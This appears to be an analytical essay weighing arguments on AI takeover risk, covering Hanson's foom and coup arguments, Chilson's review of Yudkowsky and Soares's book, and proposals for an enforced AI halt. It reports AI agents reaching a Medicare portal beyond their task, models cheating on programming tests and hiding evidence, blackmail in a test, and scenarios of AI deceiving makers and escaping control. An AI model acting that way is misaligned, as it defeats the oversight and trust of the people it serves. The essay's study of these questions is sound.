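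For the scenario to happen, Hanson argued, the AI must try to improve itself and succeed in multiplying its abilities by a factor of billions. It must also be a full agent, with its own goals and a desire to survive and control resources, although companies can profit from AI without making it one. And its values, which should start out close to its maker's, must change beyond recognition as it grows. In his Quillette essay, Hanson added that the AI's new method of improving itself must work across a wide range of tasks, that one project must keep the method secret for a long time, and that owners who test their AI heavily must fail to notice the change. He put the probability of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent", in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Linkpost* to the essay.

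Some invented numbers show why such a chain shrinks so fast. Hanson's scenario has about six parts: a sudden jump, broad gains, secrecy, agency, changed values and inattentive owners. Suppose each has a 40 percent chance and none affects the others. The chance of all six is then

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 percent. Somebody could find every part of the story fairly plausible and still be right to think the whole story very unlikely.

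The parts do affect each other, though. The correct rule is to multiply the chance of the first part by the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*, and so on down the chain. If the first part has a 40 percent chance, and each later part has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones are in place, the result is

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.13

or 13 percent, about thirty times as much. A reader commenting on the forum's *Linkpost* objected along these lines that an AI able to improve itself would for that very reason advance quickly. An AI much cleverer than its owners would presumably also find it easier to keep them from noticing.

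Some parts may be unnecessary. Yudkowsky's argument does not require an AI's values to change, since he thinks nobody knows how to give it the right values in the first place. Without that part, the first calculation gives 1 percent instead of 0.4 percent.

Another commenter on the forum described a disaster without any foom. A government in a crisis orders its cyberwarfare agent to reduce an enemy's ability to attack. The agent follows its instructions literally, wrecks power plants, dams and traffic control, and kills millions of people. The enemy then releases its own agent. Neither agent needs new values or a sudden leap in ability. If disaster can happen in several ways, it is at least as likely as the most likely of them, so the danger from AI could be large even if Hanson is right that foom is very improbable.

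Events since 2023 have made parts of the chain more plausible. Companies have chosen to build agents, although these mostly carry out tasks that people set and so fall short of the full agent Hanson had in mind. Developers also take self-improvement seriously. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn. However, nothing so far resembles an explosion within an hour, and even the acceleration in OpenAI's figures took months.

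### The coup comparison

Hanson discussed how, even without foom, an AI might become clever enough to deceive its maker about its values and then slip out of the maker's control. He compared this to a military coup, which is bad for the nation where it happens but not especially bad for the rest of the world when there are many other nations. He added that nobody can do much to prevent a coup without some idea of what the nation and its military will look like.

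Hanson's comparison of an escaped AI to a military coup works if there are many AI systems of similar strength, most of which stay under control and can help contain the one that escapes. But generals who seize power hold one territory and need people to feed and obey them, whereas an AI can copy itself to computers in other countries. Companies also run the same model for customers around the world, so a fault in it could appear in many places at about the same time. If rival developers use similar training methods, the systems meant to contain the escaped one may share its fault. A coup in a country stronger than all others combined would endanger every other country. The comparison therefore assumes that no AI will get that far ahead, which is a large part of what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about.

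In Quillette, Hanson conceded a much worse possibility, that a coalition of AIs and human allies might seize other people's property, and "Most humans might then be killed", or might starve. He thought people rarely attempt such seizures mainly because they fear legal punishment and becoming victims of the next seizure. He noted that working adults could try to kill all the retired people and take their savings, but don't. But punishment deters a group only if someone is still strong enough to punish it. The AIs might also fear one another, which could restrain them, but it is hard to see why that would protect people who had no power left.

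### AIs as descendants

In 2024 Hanson gave a different kind of answer in "AI Is Like Our Descendants", a short essay in *Reason*'s collection by Brin and colleagues. He argues that evolution has given living things two main ways of relating to others. They treat current competitors as rivals, and they nurture their descendants, even when those descendants turn out very different and win conflicts with them. For example, people on Earth might one day see people living in space as rivals, but he argues that it would make little sense to try today to prevent their existence, because both groups will be descendants of people alive now. He thinks the same holds for AIs more capable than people, which do not exist yet but will inherit much from humanity, though not its DNA, and he concludes that we should "indulge them".

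In the 2023 debate, Hanson argued that AIs were unlikely to overpower people. Here he allows that they might, and asks why that would be worse than what every generation accepts from its children. That question is about what people should value, so forecasts and measurements cannot settle it.

Hanson had tried out the idea in 2023 in conversations with the AI researcher Katja Grace, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Aaronson, which Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace objected that a future run by something that had no experiences and merely made a number go up would have lost whatever she cares about. Hanson answered that human values have always changed, and that customers who wanted AIs to have experiences would buy ones that seemed to. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy that held the values of China in 2000 BC, because something about human beings stays fairly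 constant, but he did not trust AIs to share it. Hanson replied that AIs could inherit human ideas and institutions even without human genes, but admitted that a completely uniform future would disappoint him.

Aaronson distinguished between wanting one's own group to dominate and wanting it to go on existing, and thought far more people would defend the second. This is a serious problem for Hanson, because parents expect their children to replace them eventually, but not to kill them. Comparing AIs to descendants may give people a good reason to accept gradual change over many generations, even if it leaves AIs in charge, but it gives people alive today no reason to accept being killed. Lantz makes a similar point about catastrophes, which he calls "rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores".

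The essay is also in tension with Hanson's argument from testing. In 2023 he found it reassuring that companies would constantly test and adjust their AIs' priorities. In 2024 he criticised people who want to "mind-control or enslave" future AIs so that they never come into conflict with humans. Perhaps he thinks companies should test and adjust today's products but leave later minds free. In that case somebody will have to decide when to stop adjusting them, and by then the AIs would be more capable than the people deciding.

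## Reason's answers to Yudkowsky's call for an enforced halt

Hanson addressed Yudkowsky's picture of how an AI might overpower people, but *Reason*'s printed articles of 2023 contain very little about Yudkowsky's remedy, a worldwide halt backed by force. Bailey gave it one paragraph of his July column, mostly in quotation. He quotes "We need to shut it all down" followed immediately by "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." In the TIME essay, the first sentence is part of the headline, and the second ends a passage about how unprepared researchers are, where "this" means building a superhuman AI. Anyone who reads only the column will take "this" to mean the shutdown, as if Yudkowsky were calling for something he expected to kill everyone.

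Bailey also shortened Yudkowsky's condition for an airstrike, writing that he advises one if "any entity violates" the moratorium. Yudkowsky had written about a country outside the agreement that was building a GPU cluster, and had asked governments to "be willing" to destroy the cluster. Bailey's wording would cover a company in a member state, where the police could turn off the power. It also leaves out the most objectionable part of the proposal, an airstrike on a country that never joined the moratorium and so can't violate it.

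Bailey pointed out that GPT-4 was not a superintelligence. He ended the column by quoting Hanson's remark that one can imagine "crazy scenarios wherein today is the only day to prevent Armageddon", and added that Hanson was right to oppose regulating yet. The column did not otherwise rebut Yudkowsky's call or address his claim that nobody can tell in advance which day is the last safe one.

### The book and its reviewer

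The magazine published its full answer in January 2026, when Neil Chilson reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to ITIF's *Neil Chilson*, he is a lawyer and computer scientist who works at the Abundance Institute and wrote *Getting Out of Control*, a book about leadership in a complex world. In his review, as in the book, he is interested in order that nobody designed.

Chilson presents Yudkowsky and Soares as believing that AI research will inevitably produce machines that inevitably kill everyone. But as quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), their claim that everyone would die applies only to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. They do expect somebody to build one unless governments prevent it, because companies are trying to, stand to profit, and can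 use AI to speed up the research.

The rest of the argument is roughly this. The authors say that AI is "grown, not crafted", and that engineers know as little about what a trained system's numbers will make it do as parents know about how DNA will shape their baby's behaviour. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it act as if it wants things, much as the chess program Stockfish acts as if it wants to win. But it will probably want something other than what its makers intended. Evolution, for example, favoured people who survived and had children, but it produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans, who would fare against it like a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army.

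The book also repeats Yudkowsky's argument that alignment must work on the first attempt that matters, since engineers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone. Kraus objects that the book never makes clear why there would be a sharp break between AIs that are safe to test and AIs that are not. If abilities rise gradually, each generation of AI could help make the next one safer.

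Kraus also finds much of the book's long takeover story implausible. In the story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers.

### Predicting and steering

Chilson first objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. He thinks this assumes the conclusion, since it makes any sufficiently intelligent system a "world-shaping agent" by definition. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car.

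*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, one of the book's online resources, discusses the definition. It accepts that people may define intelligence differently elsewhere, and its own examples are narrow. The stock market predicts share prices, and Stockfish steers a chessboard. Neither has the goal of shaping the world, so the definition can't have the consequence Chilson fears.

They separate the two kinds of work because training improves one more reliably than the other. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue. If its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be true, a report of 100 percent earns 0.8 on average. An honest report of 80 percent for blue and 20 percent for anything else earns only

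0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

(the authors print 0.64, apparently because they dropped the second term). That reward teaches overconfidence. If the trainers use the logarithm of the probability instead, an AI that reports a probability *q* for blue earns on average

0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log (1 − *q*)

which is highest when *q* is exactly 0.8. A logarithmic score therefore rewards honest probabilities, and two good predictors with the same information will tend to agree.

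Nobody has a comparable score for goals. Two equally skilled generals can want opposite outcomes in the same war. The authors also cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. Roughly, an agent that chooses consistently among uncertain outcomes behaves as if it had a set of beliefs and a utility function, a scale of how much it values each outcome. Evidence can correct the beliefs, but the theorem doesn't specify what the agent should value. More training data may therefore improve a system's forecasts without improving its aims.

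So the charge of circularity fails. Chilson has a stronger point if he means that no definition can show that capable AIs will have goals. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the claim that they will have goals as separate from the definition. In *Resources for Chapter 3* they write that building AIs able to do "sufficiently impressive things" will *tend* to make them want things. By wanting, they mean only that the AIs will reliably push towards certain outcomes and adapt when something gets in the way. This is a prediction about what training produces, and it could be wrong.

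They have another reason to doubt that anyone can build a superintelligence that only predicts. To predict the physical world well, a system may have to design experiments, notice that it needs stronger magnets and change its plan, all of which is steering. Chilson answers that this shows only that a system that can't act can't make some predictions, and that even a weather model able to run experiments would not control the weather. His logic is right, but companies pay for results, so they have a reason to build a system that acts if it gets better ones.

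### Who does the steering in an agent

Chilson acknowledges that companies now build agents, but he writes that the parts that set goals, plan and execute "rely on traditional, interpretable techniques". He argues that engineers grow the predictor but craft the agent around it, and can understand and control the parts they craft.

This is wrong about how most current agents work. The language model itself makes the plan, picks the commands and decides when it has finished. Engineers write an ordinary program around the model to pass it a task, run its commands and return the results. Developers train the model to act this way largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic test scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make successful behavior more likely. The model's ability to pursue a goal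 is stored in the same unreadable numbers as its ability to predict text.

Even a model's first stage of training is a poor guide to what goes on inside it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents features of the problem as spirals in a six-dimensional space and rotates them. Nobody designed that method, and it counts against Chilson's picture of an understandable machine. But it is only a way of predicting, so it doesn't show that the machine has goals.

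The surrounding program gives people some control, since it determines which tools and websites an agent can reach, but that control has limits. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 while working on a health research task. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky mentions models that write code to cheat on a programming test and then clean up the evidence.

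Chilson's phrase "prediction without steering" poorly describes a system that finds a way past an obstacle. A model that hides its cheating also steers what its evaluators see, and no engineer wrote that behaviour into the program around it.

Such behaviour is much weaker evidence about extinction. An agent can pursue its task too stubbornly without caring about its own survival or planning beyond the task. People also discovered the break-in and the cheating and could respond. The behaviour fits the claim that training for success produces something that acts as if it wants to succeed, but it doesn't support the further claims that a stronger system's goals would be fatal to people and that nobody could stop it.

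Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable predictions about present systems. They are hardly neutral, since they published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and begin by acknowledging that critics think its work will destroy the world. The online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book list blackmail by Claude in a test, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic outbursts from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and his co-authors answer that humans do all these things, so the list fits human drives better. They add that evolution could shape behaviour only through genes, whereas training adjusts every number in a network directly, so it should give developers something much closer to what they trained for.

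That last point is good, but it is less reassuring than they suggest. A model that learns to pass automatic tests may learn to cheat on them, in which case its developers have rewarded something they didn't want. An AI also doesn't need alien motives to be dangerous. As a reader of the essay remarked, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be frightening enough.

### Markets, ecosystems and pinball

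Chilson's most original objection is that people already live among powerful systems that nobody fully understands. Nobody designed markets, yet they predict scarcity, steer resources and have made the world rich. Farmers grew food for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares mistake a lack of complete understanding for a lack of control, and forget that complex systems often correct themselves.

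He is right that understanding and safety are different. But markets serve people largely because they are made of people, who buy what they want and refuse what they don't. Markets do much less for anyone with nothing to sell. Farmers learned from many failed harvests, and they weren't facing an intelligent opponent. In their online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the stock market only as a narrow predictor and don't explain why a grown system that serves its makers couldn't be a model for AI.

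Chilson also expects complex systems to limit a superintelligence. It would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to whatever it does. Many of these are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to let them run.

Chaos sets a similar limit, because in a chaotic system tiny errors of measurement grow until they swamp the forecast. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Suppose an AI could measure the ball's starting position a million times more accurately than a person can. The number of extra bounces it could predict is

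log 1,000,000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 8.6

or fewer than nine. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the general point that some tasks have a low ceiling, which even unlimited intelligence can't raise.

These limits count against the all-knowing planner that Chilson attributes to the book, but an AI in conflict with people would only need to cope with uncertainty better than they did. Pinball players win by reacting to the ball, and quicker reactions help even when long forecasts are impossible. People predict ecosystems poorly, yet they have driven many species extinct, often without meaning to.

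A stronger version of the objection is that other AIs could restrain a superintelligence. Kraus suggests that by the time one exists, there could be billions of capable AI agents with reasons to stop any one system from taking over, as well as cheap models that check its messages for signs of scheming. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep any of these systems on their side, and that the AIs could cooperate with one another and leave people out. The outcome then depends on whether people can align the weaker systems well enough, and Kraus thinks alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

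### What the ban would forbid

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to criminalise AI research and forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs without oversight. Under their plan, an international coalition would destroy rogue data centres by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike. Chilson calls the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and says it would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. He is especially struck by their assurance that it would hardly affect most people's daily lives.

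The assurance about chips is fairly believable. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* puts the price of one common AI chip at about $30,000 in mid-2025, so somebody could spend roughly $240,000 before reaching the limit. Training a leading model takes more than 100,000 such chips, which use as much electricity as a small city. A government that hid 200,000 of them in a mountain and ran them on diesel would need about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day. Inspectors could also let existing chips keep running existing systems such as ChatGPT, so people would keep many of the present benefits that Chilson fears losing. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects a similar charge against a milder plan, in which America and China would each know where all the chips were.

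The research ban is harder to defend because it would restrict speech and inquiry as well as hardware. States would make it a crime to publish certain findings or run certain experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares think the people with the necessary skills probably number in the hundreds or low thousands, but they mention that tens of millions of software engineers might acquire those skills.

Controls on chips would also have to tighten over time. As researchers find better methods, fewer chips are needed to build a dangerous AI, so the limit has to fall towards what ordinary people own. Yudkowsky and Soares know this. In the resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to the question of how governments could stop everyone without putting spyware on every computer with "By acting soon." They concede that delay would mean a greater loss of personal freedom, and that monitoring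 can't last forever, so the world would need another way out. One they favour is to make humans more intelligent, in the hope that they could then solve alignment. Chilson's word "permanent" is therefore unfair to what they intend, though nobody knows when this way out would be ready.

*Can a technology really be stopped?* says, perhaps to libertarians' surprise, that humanity regulates technology far too much, and that America's drug regulator kills more people by delaying medicines than it saves. It treats superintelligence as an exception because the technology would kill people who never chose to use it.

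### Airstrikes and lawful force

That exception matters to the dispute over force because most libertarians accept force in defence of people whom someone else endangers. In 2023 Yudkowsky answered critics who called his proposal violent by distinguishing lawful from unlawful force, a distinction he explains more fully in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He recalls reading as a child the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, and concluding that government is violence. He still thinks that force stands behind every law, but he argues that people in a well-run state can predict and avoid it, unlike the force used by bandits or terrorists, because they know nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes.

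Predictability is a real difference between enforcing a treaty and setting off a truck bomb. It is a weaker answer to the charge of authoritarianism, because a tyrant's rules can also be perfectly predictable. Yudkowsky acknowledges this with his example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest.

Chilson had warned in January that talk of certain extinction could invite terrorism, and noted that the book cautions against violence only in a two-sentence footnote. By April someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* Yudkowsky argues at length that such attacks can't prevent extinction. He says that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, his employers would replace him, and that if one company collapsed, others would buy its chips. Stopping 5 percent of research would delay extinction only a little, he argues,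 and violence would turn the public against the cause. This is persuasive, but because it rests on the futility of attacks, it gives no reason for restraint to someone convinced that his own would work. Chilson's warning is a reason to write carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Yudkowsky also protests in the essay that opponents invent quotations in which he calls for "nuking datacenters". He never proposed that in TIME, but in an earlier interview he had imagined a treaty under which America and China would both use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. He later withdrew the example and apologised for it.

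Yudkowsky's current example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks the allies should warn that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If North Korea then threatened nuclear retaliation, they should not back down. He wants them to say so well in advance, because he thinks wars often start when one side fails to foresee what the other will fight over.

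Even with a clear warning, a strike on a state outside the treaty wouldn't be treaty enforcement, because that state never accepted the treaty's penalties. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so the allies would have to claim that a data centre amounted to an attack on them. Yudkowsky cites Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor as a precedent, but the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

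A halt would also be hard to verify in countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that inspectors need physical access to check what existing chips are doing, and those countries would have no duty to let them in. The allies might see a large data centre from space and still not know whether it was being used to train a superintelligence or forecast the weather. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any government that understood the threat would want to join, out of fear for its own survival. If so, strikes would seldom be necessary. But the countries left outside would mostly be those whose leaders judged the evidence differently, as Chilson does, and the allies would be bombing them over that disagreement.

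Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons in reply to those who say that only a world tyranny could enforce a ban on AI. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, yet governments slowed it greatly without making everyone on Earth obey the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a fair reply to the objection about tyranny. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the world has survived each failure. Yudkowsky argues that one superintelligence anywhere is enough to kill everyone, so a ban on AI would have to prevent every one.
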